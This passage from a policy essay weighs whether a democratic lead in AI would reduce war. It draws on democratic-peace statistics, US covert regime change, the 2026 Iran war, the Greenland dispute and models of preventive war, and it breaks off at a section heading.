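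The disagreement here is one side's estimate of its chance of winning minus its opponent's estimate of that chance. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy are in a dispute worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. If the democracy thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the autocracy puts that chance at 50%, the democracy will accept no less than 60 points and the autocracy will give up no more than 60, so they can settle only at 60. If drones cut the democracy's losses from fighting to 2 points, it will demand at least 68, and no settlement is possible. But if better intelligence then leads both sides to put the democracy's chance at 60%, the democracy will accept as little as 58 and the autocracy will give up as much as 70, so they can settle again.

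AI can therefore make war more likely by reducing the burden of fighting, and less likely by making the outcome easier to predict. The second effect requires both sides to have good information. A democracy with much better AI might know how a war would end, but its opponent might not believe it, and the democracy could be unwilling to prove its strength if that meant revealing a secret weapon. A large lead could then reduce the burden of war without leading the two sides to agree on who would win.

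AI could also help leaders avoid mistakes by giving them better advice. The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) leaves open whether AI will improve or degrade decisions about war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect will depend more on psychology and organizations than on the technology. It suggests that the United States and China could agree to keep humans involved in early-warning systems, since both want to avoid an accidental war. Such an agreement would protect a democracy and an autocracy without requiring a democratic lead in AI.

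Drones can bomb more accurately than piloted aircraft because they can fly lower without putting a pilot at risk. During NATO's air war over Yugoslavia, pilots stayed high enough to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. Greater precision may save civilians in a given strike, but if it also makes governments willing to strike more often, the total number of deaths could still rise.

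## Wars between democracies and non-democracies

The United States and China are a mixed pair, so the record of peace between democracies does not cover them. Anyone who expects a stronger United States to leave China in peace must assume the monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful than other states towards everyone (premise 5). Political scientists have tested this claim by counting wars, deaths and first moves, and they disagree about whether it is true. They disagree less about mixed pairs, which come into conflict more often than pairs of democracies and, in most of the recent studies, more often than pairs of autocracies.

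### How often democracies go to war

For years, researchers who rejected the monadic claim cited Small and Singer's 1976 study. Small and Singer took 93 wars fought between 1816 and 1965, compared those that involved democracies with the rest, and found no significant difference in length or deadliness. But as Ray notes, democracies could have been 99% less likely to go to war and still have fought wars just as long and deadly.

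Benoit (1996), in *Democracies Really Are More Pacific (in General)*, describes the flaw in terms of probability. Small and Singer's sample could show how likely a state at war was to be a democracy, but the monadic claim is about how likely a democracy is to be at war. The two are related as follows:

P(war | democracy) = P(democracy | war) × P(war) / P(democracy)

Suppose 20% of states at war are democracies. If democracies are also 20% of all states, they fight as often as the average state, but if they are 40% of all states, they fight half as often. Small and Singer lacked the data to tell these cases apart.

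Benoit counted the wars that each of 101 countries fought between 1960 and 1980 and analyzed them with a statistical model for counts of events. The model predicted 0.79 wars for a country at the bottom of one democracy scale and 0.25 for a country at the top. With a list that included smaller conflicts, the figures were 1.84 and 0.73. However, the difference almost vanished once he controlled for energy use per person, a rough measure of economic development. Benoit argued that development and democracy are hard to separate, and that there was no good theory of why development should bring peace. Gartzke later supplied one, arguing that rich countries gain less from seizing territory.

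Rummel (1995), in *Democracies Are Less Warlike Than Other Regimes*, objected to measuring how warlike a state is by counting its wars. Britain lost 34 soldiers in the Boxer Rebellion and the Soviet Union lost 7.5 million in the Second World War, but each counts as one war. Rummel thought a country's own battle deaths were a better measure, because voters turn against a war as their losses grow. In Small and Singer's data, excluding the two world wars, democracies lost an average of 5,059 soldiers and other states 38,436. Small and Singer had dismissed this difference as insignificant, but Rummel found a mistake in their calculation, and Singer accepted the correction.

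A country can also have low losses because it is good at killing the enemy. Rummel's measure would count a democracy as peaceful even if it destroyed a foreign army without losing anyone. In a conference draft, *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, Quackenbush and Rudy (2006) estimated deaths on both sides, controlling for the two countries' power. Democracies lost about 6,000 soldiers per war and other states about 22,300, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But democracies killed about 52,300 enemy soldiers per war and other states about 11,000, a statistically significant difference. An autocracy worried about a democracy with much better weapons would care about how many enemy soldiers democracies kill.

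Democracies may also take part in many wars because they help each other. Raknerud and Hegre (1997), in *The Hazard of War*, found that democracies' tendency to join each other's wars was much stronger than their tendency to avoid fighting one another. They concluded that this explains why democracies are in wars as often as autocracies. Suppose each autocracy gets into two wars a century and each democracy only one. If one other democracy joins each democracy's war and nobody joins the autocracies, the average democracy also ends up in two wars. Democracies would then get into fewer new conflicts, but those conflicts would be more likely to become large wars. A coalition like Amodei's, whose members promise to defend each other, could deter some attacks, but it would also bring more countries into any war it failed to prevent.

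### A low total can hide a high risk

Even if democracies fought fewer wars than autocracies overall, they could still be especially likely to fight autocracies. In an invented world, suppose that the yearly risk of war per 1,000 pairs is 0.1 for two democracies, 3 for a mixed pair and 2 for two autocracies. Every country has ten democratic and ten autocratic partners. The number of wars each can expect in 1,000 years is:

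- democracy: (10 × 0.1) + (10 × 3) = 31
- autocracy: (10 × 3) + (10 × 2) = 50

The democracy's risk of war with each autocracy is 50% higher than the risk between two autocracies. Its total risk of war is still lower than an autocracy's, but only because it almost never fights the other ten democracies. A monadic test, which compares countries' total risk, would therefore find the democracy more peaceful.

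The totals also depend on how many democracies there are. With two democratic partners and 18 autocratic ones, the democracy could expect 54.2 wars and the autocracy 42, although the risk for each kind of pair is unchanged. In this example, democracies look more warlike than autocracies until they make up about 26% of each country's partners, and more peaceful after that. This could be one reason studies of different periods disagree about the monadic claim. *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics* applies similar reasoning to the systemic claim about the world as a whole.

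Quackenbush and Rudy's estimates for 1816 to 2001 suggest that the real risks follow a similar pattern, at least for militarized disputes. Among pairs with a realistic opportunity to fight, the yearly probability of a dispute was 0.35% for two full democracies, 0.32% for two full autocracies and 1.08% for one of each. If a democracy and an autocracy each faced ten democracies and ten autocracies, they would have almost the same total risk, about one dispute every seven years. But for either of them, a state with the opposite kind of government would be about three times as dangerous as one with the same kind.

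An influential 1992 study by Stuart Bremer had found instead that pairs of non-democracies were more dangerous than pairs with at least one democracy. Quackenbush and Rudy report that when Halvard Buhaug later checked this result, it disappeared under methods that allow for the link between one year and the next. It reversed when he replaced Bremer's measure of democracy with one based on Polity. In their published article (2009), Quackenbush and Rudy used four measures of democracy and found "little, if any" support for the monadic claim. The evidence that mixed pairs are more dangerous than pairs of autocracies is therefore fairly good for disputes, though it depends partly on how researchers measure democracy and model time.

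These are averages over very different pairs of countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons and trade far less than the United States and China do, so they cannot show how likely those two countries are to fight. But they don't support the idea that having one democracy in a pair makes the two countries less likely to fight.

### Who makes the first move

A democracy could be in many disputes only because autocracies keep provoking it. To test this, researchers split each pair into two *directed dyads*. One records whether France started a dispute with Germany, and the other records whether Germany started one with France. Quackenbush and Rudy's draft gives the following chances of starting a dispute, where 100 is the chance that one non-democracy starts a dispute with another:

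| Who starts it | Against a democracy | Against a non-democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 84 | 132 |
| Non-democracy | 180 | 100 |

On these figures, non-democracies start about 58% of the disputes in mixed pairs (180 out of 312), which supports the view that democracies are more often the target than the aggressor. But a democracy is about a third more likely than a non-democracy to start a dispute with a non-democracy, while Premise 5 requires it to be less likely.

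Rousseau, Gelpi and colleagues (1996) provide the best evidence for the premise in *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88*. They examined individual states rather than pairs and found signs of a strong monadic effect at an earlier stage of conflict, the onset of crises. This suggests that democracies were less likely to get into crises whoever the opponent was. Once a crisis had begun, a democracy's willingness to use violence first depended mostly on whether the other side was also a democracy.

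Rousseau and colleagues also controlled for whether a state was satisfied with the status quo, since a satisfied state has little reason to start a fight. According to Quackenbush and Rudy, having one democracy in a pair had a weak calming effect that disappeared with this control. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the entente will be restrained. Amodei wants democracies to contain autocracies and weaken them from the inside, so a coalition that followed his advice would not be satisfied with the status quo.

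In *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues (2017) examined which part of democracy matters, using 423 cases from 1951 to 2006 in which one state set off a crisis with another. They separated political competition (whether an opposition can realistically replace the government) from limits on the executive and how widely people can take part in politics. Only competition was associated with starting fewer crises against democracies. Limits on the executive showed no such association, which is discouraging for proposals to restrain military AI mainly through oversight by legislatures and courts.

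Goldsmith and colleagues think that leaders who face strong opposition at home choose conflicts they can defend to the public. An attack on a democracy is hard to defend because the target looks legitimate, a negotiated settlement seems possible, and democracies tend to fight well. An attack on an autocracy is easier to defend because the government can claim that its quarrel is with a dictator, not the people. The opposition may even criticize a leader for doing too little, as Republicans did when they accused Truman of being soft on communism. Political competition would therefore make democracies less likely to attack each other, but no less likely to attack autocracies.

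Their estimates fit this account. With each state's democracy score running from 0 to 20, the effect of the initiator's democracy on the risk of a crisis is roughly:

0.022 − 0.003 × target's score

More democratic states are more likely than less democratic ones to start a crisis with a full autocracy. The effect becomes negative when the target's score passes about 7. China's score in the last published Polity data was equivalent to 3. The estimate for competition alone was also positive against a full autocracy, but it was not statistically significant.

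Williams (2026), in a textbook chapter on the democratic peace, found the same pattern in confrontations from 1816 to 2014, using democracy scores that combine several datasets. The more democratic a state was, the more likely it was to start a confrontation with a clear non-democracy and the less likely to start one with a clear democracy. Non-democracies were also less likely to attack each other than democracies were to be attacked by them. Williams calls this a "non-democratic peace" and warns that it could result from the choice of democracy scores or the form of the model. The agreement with Quackenbush and Rudy makes that explanation less likely, although both studies cover much of the same history.

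### Doyle on liberal imprudence

Michael Doyle, who revived Kant's argument in the 1980s, wrote in 1983 that liberal states were "as aggressive and war prone" as any other states in their relations with non-liberal ones (quoted in Rummel). He thought the same principles explained both the peace among liberal states and their wars with non-liberal ones.

Like other normative explanations, his starts with the trust that liberals place in governments based on consent. They see a government that rules by force as already at war with its own people, so they see no reason to trust it abroad. Trade, travel and shared institutions also give people in liberal countries an interest in staying at peace with each other, and these ties are usually weaker with a closed society.

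Doyle argued that this distrust makes liberal states *imprudent*, meaning that they act against their own long-term interests. With powerful autocracies, they miss chances to negotiate arms control that would benefit both sides, because they treat any agreement as a trick. With weak ones, they intervene to protect rights or property and often leave the country no freer. At other times they neglect threats or allies. Doyle accepted that distrust of a particular autocracy could be justified. But distrust can also be self-fulfilling, if the autocracy arms itself against a democracy that refuses to deal with it.

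The survey experiment by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks supports part of this account. Respondents found a country developing nuclear weapons more threatening if it was an autocracy, and had fewer moral objections to bombing it. The experiment does not show that they were imprudent, since some extra suspicion is reasonable if autocracies start more of the disputes in mixed pairs. Doyle's argument is more persuasive as an explanation of missed agreements. Aschenbrenner, for example, dismisses an early AI treaty with China because either side could gain so much by cheating. That is a reason to demand good verification, but a liberal government that assumed China would cheat might never find out whether such verification was possible.

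### The 2026 war with Iran

The most recent large war between democracies and an autocracy began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to the Associated Press in *U.S., Israel launch attack on Iran* (2026). Donald Trump announced "major combat operations" in a video statement, which PBS News published in *Read Trump's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026). He claimed that Iran was still developing its nuclear programme and planned to build missiles that could reach the United States, and urged Iranians to "take over your government". Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu called Iran an existential threat and spoke of helping Iranians take control of their future, according to a summary of NPR's reporting in This Was News' *News on February 28, 2026* (2026).

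The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and Hezbollah and later the Houthis joined the war on Iran's side, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Trump had predicted four to five weeks of war, but the conflict was still unresolved after six months, as ABC News reported in *US marks 6 months of war with Iran* (2026). The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but talks stalled and fighting escalated again in July. At the start of September, the United States was still bombing targets in Iran, and Iran was firing back across the region, according to the Associated Press in *US military completes latest strikes on Iran* (2026).

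A researcher using directed dyads would record two mixed pairs, with the democracy as the initiator in both. The war closely fits the explanations above, though a single war cannot show how often democracies attack autocracies. The claims about nuclear weapons and missiles were largely arguments for preventive war, since they concerned what Iran might be able to do later. The appeals to the Iranian people distinguished them from their rulers, as Goldsmith and colleagues would expect of leaders who have to defend a war at home. Trump's forecast of a short war fits the selectorate model, in which democratic leaders fight when they expect to win, but it also shows that they can badly misjudge how long winning will take.

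Defenders of the monadic claim could reply, as Rummel did, that it does not matter who strikes first, because a democracy may have to attack a hostile state that is preparing to attack it. His example was Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt. Supporters of the 2026 war could make the same case, since Iran has long been hostile to Israel and has supported groups that attack it. But China would find little reassurance in a rule that excuses any first strike against a hostile autocracy.

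They could also point to Polity's notice that the United States is no longer a democracy, so the American attack would not count against democracies, though Israel's part in it still would. This reply would also undermine the case for a democratic lead in AI, because the United States would be the coalition's strongest member.

### What kind of autocracy China is

Comparing democracies with "autocracies" puts very different governments in one group. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks sorted autocracies by whether senior figures in the regime can punish or remove the leader, and by whether the leader and those figures are civilians or soldiers. She called a civilian regime a *machine* if party officials can remove the leader and a *boss* regime if nobody can. The military equivalents are *junta* and *strongman* regimes.

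Weeks found that machines, which are autocracies run by civilian party elites, were no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts. Juntas and personal dictatorships, whether led by civilians (bosses) or military officers (strongmen), were more likely to start them. Party officials who stand to lose their positions after a failed war have a reason to stop a reckless leader, much as voters do. Officers in a junta can also remove their leader, but they tend to have more faith in force. A personal dictator has no one to restrain him, and people who seize sole power are often comfortable with violence.

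An older study that Rummel cites is consistent with the part of this argument about military regimes. It covered 278 international crises from 1929 to 1979. Democracies responded to a crisis with violence 30% of the time, civilian autocracies 33% and military regimes 50%. Democracies relied mainly on full-scale war in 21% of cases, civilian autocracies in 18% and military regimes in 39%. These figures do not control for power or geography, and they group together civilian autocracies where elites can constrain the leader ("machines") and those where one person dominates ("bosses").

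China is harder to classify than it was 20 years ago. Under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, it was close to what Weeks calls a machine, because senior party leaders shared power and leaders stepped down after about ten years. Xi Jinping has moved it towards rule by a boss. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022, and he has purged many senior generals. By Weeks's reasoning, the shrinking number of people who could stop Xi from starting a war is a greater danger than China's lack of elections.

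China's record does not fit these types well. It invaded Vietnam in 1979, after Mao's death, when party leaders were beginning to share power again, and it has not fought a full-scale war under Xi. Ordinary Chinese people may be no more warlike than voters in democracies. In a 2016 experiment that Goldsmith and colleagues cite, Chinese citizens were significantly less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. But China has no opposition party that could use this reluctance to weaken Xi politically.

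Weeks's findings support the case for a democratic lead in one respect. If AI lets a dictator replace the officials and officers who could remove him, as Aschenbrenner fears, it could turn a machine into a more dangerous boss regime. But the findings also weaken the assumption that autocracies are necessarily more aggressive than democracies. If senior officials in Beijing could still remove a reckless leader, her results would give no reason to expect China to start more conflicts than the United States.

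## Coercion that falls short of war

The research on mixed pairs counts wars and militarized disputes, but a powerful state can also coerce a weaker one by funding a coup, sabotaging factories, breaking into computer networks, cutting off trade or refusing to sell technology. These actions count as war only if armies fight and at least 1,000 people die in battle. A democratic lead in AI could therefore reduce the number of wars and still leave other countries with much to fear from the leading state.

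### What the datasets leave out

The dispute data cover more than the war data, including naval blockades in which nobody dies. But they exclude sanctions and export controls, however harmful, and usually miss cyberattacks and secretly funded coups because no army moves openly.

Threats are harder to classify. The data include explicit threats of force, but Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found in 2012 that coders had often recorded their outcomes wrongly, so the data are a poor guide to how often threats work. The data also omit cases in which a weak state gives way before anyone has threatened it.

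These gaps matter most when one state is much stronger than the other. Suppose a weaker state holds something worth 100 points, and fighting to keep it would cost 10 points, win or lose. The most it would give up to avoid a war is:

value of what it holds × stronger state's chance of winning + weaker state's cost of fighting

If the two sides are evenly matched, the threatened state will give up as much as 60 points to avoid war. If its opponent has a 95% chance of winning, the formula gives 105, so the threatened state would rather hand over everything than fight. If neither case ends in war, a researcher counting wars would record both pairs of states as peaceful. A large lead in AI could move many pairs from the first case to the second.

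The formula assumes that the weaker state knows the odds and expects no further demands. Governments often misjudge the odds or refuse on principle to give in. Iran kept fighting two much stronger militaries in 2026, so overwhelming strength does not always make war unnecessary.

### Covert action in the Cold War

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used declassified documents to count American attempts between 1947 and 1989 to replace foreign governments or keep unfriendly parties out of power. She found 64 covert attempts and six open ones. Of the covert attempts, 25 ended with a US-backed government in power and 39 failed.

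Eighteen of the covert attempts, or 28%, targeted democracies. That is fewer than O'Rourke would expect if the United States had chosen its targets at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 64 cases, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but there is no sign that being a democracy offered much protection.

These 18 cases differ greatly in severity. In 12 of them, the United States secretly tried to influence an election, for example by supporting anti-communist parties in Italy. In the other six, its efforts directly or indirectly replaced elected leaders with authoritarian governments. Those six are much stronger evidence against the idea that democracies respect each other's governments, because secretly paying a political party is interference but hard to call force.

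Forsythe's *Democracy, War, and Covert Action* (1992) confirmed that the United States threatened or used covert force against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Nicaragua. None of these governments posed a clear and present danger to American territory or independence. Forsythe thought Washington defined its security so broadly that it acted against possible future Soviet gains. He also pointed out that the need for voters' consent, which is supposed to keep democracies out of major wars, had no effect on secret decisions that were likely to lead to few American deaths.

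### The case of Chile

Chile is the hardest of these cases for defenders of the theory, because it had been a democracy for decades. The socialist Salvador Allende came first in its presidential election in September 1970. Within two weeks, according to Schlotterbeck's *Chile*, President Nixon had ordered the CIA to keep Allende from taking office and to promote a coup. The American company ITT, which had large holdings in the country, offered the CIA $1 million to stop Allende.

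Allende took office anyway. Documents described by the National Security Archive show that the CIA then built ties with officers in the Chilean military, tried to split Allende's coalition, supported opposition parties and ran propaganda through friendly media. The Chilean military overthrew him in September 1973.

Lockhart finds in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?* that the CIA's interventions in Chilean elections were at most modestly effective, and that shifting coalitions among Chileans explain the results better. This affects how much responsibility the United States bears for what happened, but it matters less for democratic peace theory, because a government that respected a fellow democracy would not have made the attempt.

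*Overt Peace, Covert War?* (Downes and Lilley 2010) uses the US intervention in Chile to test three explanations for the democratic peace. The intervention was highly inconsistent with the explanations based on norms and on checks and balances. It fitted selectorate theory better, since that theory does not assume that leaders respect other democracies. But the theory also expects democratic leaders to avoid conspicuous failures, and these operations were unlikely to succeed and likely to become public. Because Chile is a single case in which the United States did intervene, it can't show how often norms or institutions have stopped a president from approving a similar plan.

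### What secrecy shows

*Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War*, a paper from Stanford University, collects several replies from defenders of the theory. They argue that the targets were not stable, long-term democracies, that covert action falls short of war, and that secrecy gave liberal norms and institutions in the United States no chance to work. The paper adds that those institutions may even have prevented open war by forcing presidents to act covertly.

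O'Rourke partly agrees, arguing that leaders act covertly when they expect other countries to regard an intervention as illegitimate, because secrecy lets them break a norm while appearing to respect it. If presidents feel they have to evade a norm, it has some force. The norm can also limit the harm, because a government that wants to keep its intervention secret cannot invade.

But leaders have other reasons to act secretly. In Chile, secrecy denied Allende the chance to rally nationalists against American interference. The United States also acted covertly in 46 cases against non-democracies, where no norm of peace between democracies applied. Even if all six open attempts were against non-democracies, that could be chance. It would happen about 16% of the time if the target's type of government did not affect the choice between open and covert action. Secrecy alone is therefore weak evidence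 that American leaders felt restrained because their target was a democracy.

The reply about the targets' democratic standing is more convincing for some countries than for others. O'Rourke calls France, Guatemala and Chile well-established democracies, but Guatemala had been a democracy for only about ten years when its government fell in 1954. In France, the United States supported some elected politicians against others. Chile is therefore the clearest case of an attempt to promote a coup in an established democracy.

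The political scientist Michael Poznansky offers another defence, arguing that American leaders did not feel bound by democratic norms when they thought an election might bring communists to power. O'Rourke answers that many left-wing parties had promised to work within democracy, and that American officials sometimes acknowledged this. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, complained that Chile might go communist "due to the irresponsibility of its own people", which suggests he knew Chileans were choosing freely and objected to their choice. If a powerful democracy can set democratic norms aside whenever it dislikes how another country votes, those norms give weaker democracies little security.

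### Chip controls, isolation and subversion

Amodei's strategy includes chip controls, isolating holdouts and subverting autocracies. None of these would count as a war, and most would not count as militarized disputes. But Amodei's list of ways a country with powerful AI might dominate the world includes cyber operations, influence operations and manufacturing as well as superior weapons, so he recognizes that a country could lose its independence without losing a conventional war.

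Some of these measures are more coercive than others. An export control can keep a rival weaker without demanding anything of it. Countries have no general right to buy each other's best technology, and a government has good reason not to sell chips to an army that might use them against it.

Denial becomes coercion when the coalition offers to end it in exchange for a change in policy. The entente strategy does this by offering AI's benefits in return for support. The pressure this creates depends on how much the benefits are worth. Losing access to a slightly better chatbot would not force a government to change its policy. But if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei predicts, a country without access could lose many lives that the technology would have saved. Its government might have little choice but to comply, even though the coalition never threatened force.

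Advocates can reply that all of this is milder than war and may prevent one. Export controls do not kill people directly, and governments can lift them. If the controls keep an aggressive autocracy behind, it may never become strong enough to attack its neighbours. They would also allow more time for work on safety, a benefit that does not depend on forcing China to do anything.

This defence is persuasive for narrow controls on militarily important technology, if the alternative is a war or an autocracy with the strongest AI. If there would have been no war anyway, the measures add coercion without preventing one. The defence is weaker for subversion, the measure closest to the Cold War operations. O'Rourke found that most of the covert attempts she counted failed, and in a 2016 article she and Alexander Downes argued that foreign-imposed regime change seldom improves relations between the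 countries involved. The democratic peace is a finding about wars between democracies, so it does not establish how much pressure short of war a democracy should put on an autocracy.

### The dispute over Greenland

The entente strategy also relies on its members not coercing each other. The United States and Denmark are both NATO members and democracies in V-Dem's data, but from 2025 they were in a serious dispute over Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. Donald Trump wanted the United States to take it over and had not ruled out force.

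In August 2025, the Danish broadcaster DR reported that at least three Americans connected to Trump had been running covert influence operations in Greenland. One had allegedly compiled a list of Greenlanders friendly to the United States. DR could not establish whether anyone had ordered the operations, and the Associated Press could not confirm the report, according to PBS NewsHour's *Denmark summons U.S. envoy over claims of interference in Greenland* (2025). The episode shows what Denmark suspected but does not establish that the American government was involved.

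On 7 January 2026, the White House press secretary said that using the military to acquire Greenland was "always an option" (Fortune, 2026). Trump then publicly threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries, all of which had sent troops to the island. The tariffs would have started at 10% in February and risen to 25% in June unless the countries negotiated a transfer of Greenland (Boak, Weissert and Madhani, 2026, *Trump seems to be changing his mind on Greenland*).

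Denmark took the possibility of an attack seriously. DR later reported that Danish troops had taken explosives to Greenland in January to destroy runways if American aircraft tried to land, and that Denmark had flown in blood supplies, according to Fox News' *Denmark secretly prepared to blow up Greenland's runways to stop U.S. aircraft*. But Ukrainian News' *Denmark deploying troops and preparing to blow up airstrips in Greenland* noted that DR's sources had no intelligence that the United States was preparing to attack.

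On 21 January, Trump ruled out force in a speech at Davos. Hours later, he dropped the tariff threat after agreeing on the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary general. The White House said Trump had got everything he wanted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested other possible reasons for the retreat, including a sharp fall in American stock and bond markets and worries about consumer prices.

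The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in September that left Greenland under Danish sovereignty but allowed new American military sites and gave the United States a say over sensitive foreign investment (Percival, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, 2026). The agreement has no expiry date and would require an independent Greenland to stay in NATO. Greenland's parliament approved it by 16 votes to 0, with seven members voting neither for nor against (B.T., *Grønlands parlament stemmer ja til USA-aftale*, 2026). Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0 on 19 November (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026).

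The United States did not invade or annex Greenland or impose the tariffs, so the dispute fits the claim that democracies rarely fight each other. Researchers who code conflicts might record a militarized dispute if they treat the White House statement as a threat of force or the Danish deployment as a display of force, but they would not count the tariff threat.

The dispute is harder to reconcile with the idea that democracies trust each other not to attack, because Denmark prepared to blow up its own runways in case an ally attacked. It is also unclear how much the threats achieved, since a 1951 agreement already let the United States expand its forces in Greenland. The unanimous votes show that legislators preferred the deal to the alternatives, but those included another round of threats. Denmark's foreign minister said that the deal removed all uncertainty over the territory but that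 trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, 2026, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*). Smaller members of an AI coalition would have similar reasons for caution if they depended on the United States for chips and defence, even if they never expected an American invasion.

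## The risk that an autocracy attacks before the lead becomes decisive

Most of the case for a democratic lead concerns what democracies would do with powerful AI once they had it. But a lead takes time to build, and an autocracy that expects to be unable to resist the democracies in a few years may prefer to fight before then. That would be a preventive war, begun to stop an opponent from becoming stronger, and it could happen even if the leading democracy had no intention of attacking anyone.

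### Why a promise may not keep the peace

James Fearon set out the basic argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell extended it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Even when both sides would prefer a settlement to fighting, a side that is growing stronger will later be able to demand more than the settlement gave it. It can promise not to, but no higher authority can enforce that promise. This *commitment problem* can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is, so better intelligence does not solve it.

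A simple version of the model shows when the weakening side attacks. Suppose the United States and China are disputing something worth one point a year, and the United States is pulling ahead. China would win a war now with probability *p*, and the war would settle the dispute for good. China would also lose *c* points a year from lasting war damage. It values each year at *d* times the year before, with *d* slightly below 1. Over all future years, attacking now is worth (p − c) / (1 − d) to China.

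If China waits, the best offer the United States can make this year is everything in dispute, which is worth one point. By next year, China's chance of winning has fallen by *s*. From then on, the United States has to offer only what China could gain by fighting at those worse odds, which is p − s − c a year, or nothing if that is below zero. China therefore does better by attacking when:

(p − c) / (1 − d) > 1 + d × max(0, p − s − c) / (1 − d)

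Let *p* be 0.5, *d* 0.9 and *c* 0.2. Attacking is then worth 3 points. If the balance of power is stable, waiting is worth up to 3.7, so China keeps the peace. If China's chance of winning is about to drop from 50% to 30%, waiting is worth at most 1.9, so it attacks. With these values, China attacks if it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than about eight percentage points.

The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. A drop of 30 points spread over ten years is only three points a year, and the United States could make up for each year's loss with concessions. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave no time for such concessions.

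The result changes when war is more destructive. If *c* is 0.45, attacking is worth only half a point to China, while waiting is worth at least the one point it can get this year, so no shift in power, however large, makes an attack worthwhile. This is the logic of nuclear deterrence, since a state would rather lose power than fight a ruinous war.

But that calculation assumes that China can lose no more by waiting than whatever is in dispute. Losing an AI race could also mean a lasting loss of *L* points a year, for example if the United States overthrew China's government. If China had no bargaining power left, waiting would be worth 1 − 9*L*. An attack with a *c* of 0.45 would again be better than waiting once *L* exceeded about 0.06. If war lost China a full point a year, as much as the prize itself, *L* would have to exceed about 0.67. Deterrence can fail if China's leaders see defeat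 in the race as nearly as bad as nuclear war.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

China can destroy American cities, so the United States could not safely invade it or remove its leaders unless AI could first disable China's nuclear forces. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that AI could do this. The United States would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, in an operation it could never test in advance. If China had 50 mobile launchers and the United States had a 99% chance of destroying each one, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one survived.

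Fearon suggests that China could also make the task harder with decoys, random choices that no computer could predict, and command systems cut off from outside networks. It could even put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of American anti-submarine forces. He considers a perfect missile defence less likely still, since an attacker could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle small bombs into a city. He gives North Korea as an example of what a few nuclear weapons can do. Its economy is tiny, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not stopped its nuclear programme.

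Some of these countermeasures, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities or missiles that nobody can contact after launch, might preserve deterrence while making an accidental nuclear war more likely. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

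Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less willing to guess what superintelligence could do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they suggest that people debating whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of reply. He argues that if we can credit AI with any power that physics allows, we cannot sensibly compare policies. He also argues that racing to get such a power first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

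Fearon's argument is more useful while AI still depends on sensors, missiles and factories that can fail. But whether China starts a preventive war depends on what its leaders believe. Miles Brundage, writing in the same Perry World House volume, argues that a government might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons. The Cold War powers had years to develop stable deterrence and ways to communicate, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

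### A dilemma for advocates of a race

If Fearon is right that a lead in AI cannot overcome China's nuclear weapons, the danger of a preventive war is small, but the lead also has little value because it would not let democracies impose a peace on China. If he is wrong, the lead is worth much more and China has a much stronger reason to stop it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a US race to superintelligence on the grounds that it could provoke an attack. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Under those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might respond with limited strikes on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that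 the United States would not escalate to a full nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman think a race could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous amounts of power and equipment. Or China might leave the American project alone because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning. That would require a very close race, in which the United States would not have the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

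Espionage makes the dilemma worse. If China can steal American research, it may keep up and eliminate the lead. If American security prevents the theft, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do best to hold back. They illustrate this with a game in which each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it wins and gets 2 points, while the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. But if winning alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Advocates of a democratic lead value winning alone highly because they fear what China would do with a victory, so they need much stronger verification before they can accept a deal.

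Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against someone who expects the United States to gain a sudden and overwhelming advantage. A government that expected AI to improve its position gradually could favour staying ahead without accepting the argument's assumptions, and a gradual lead would give China less reason to attack.

### How likely is an attack?

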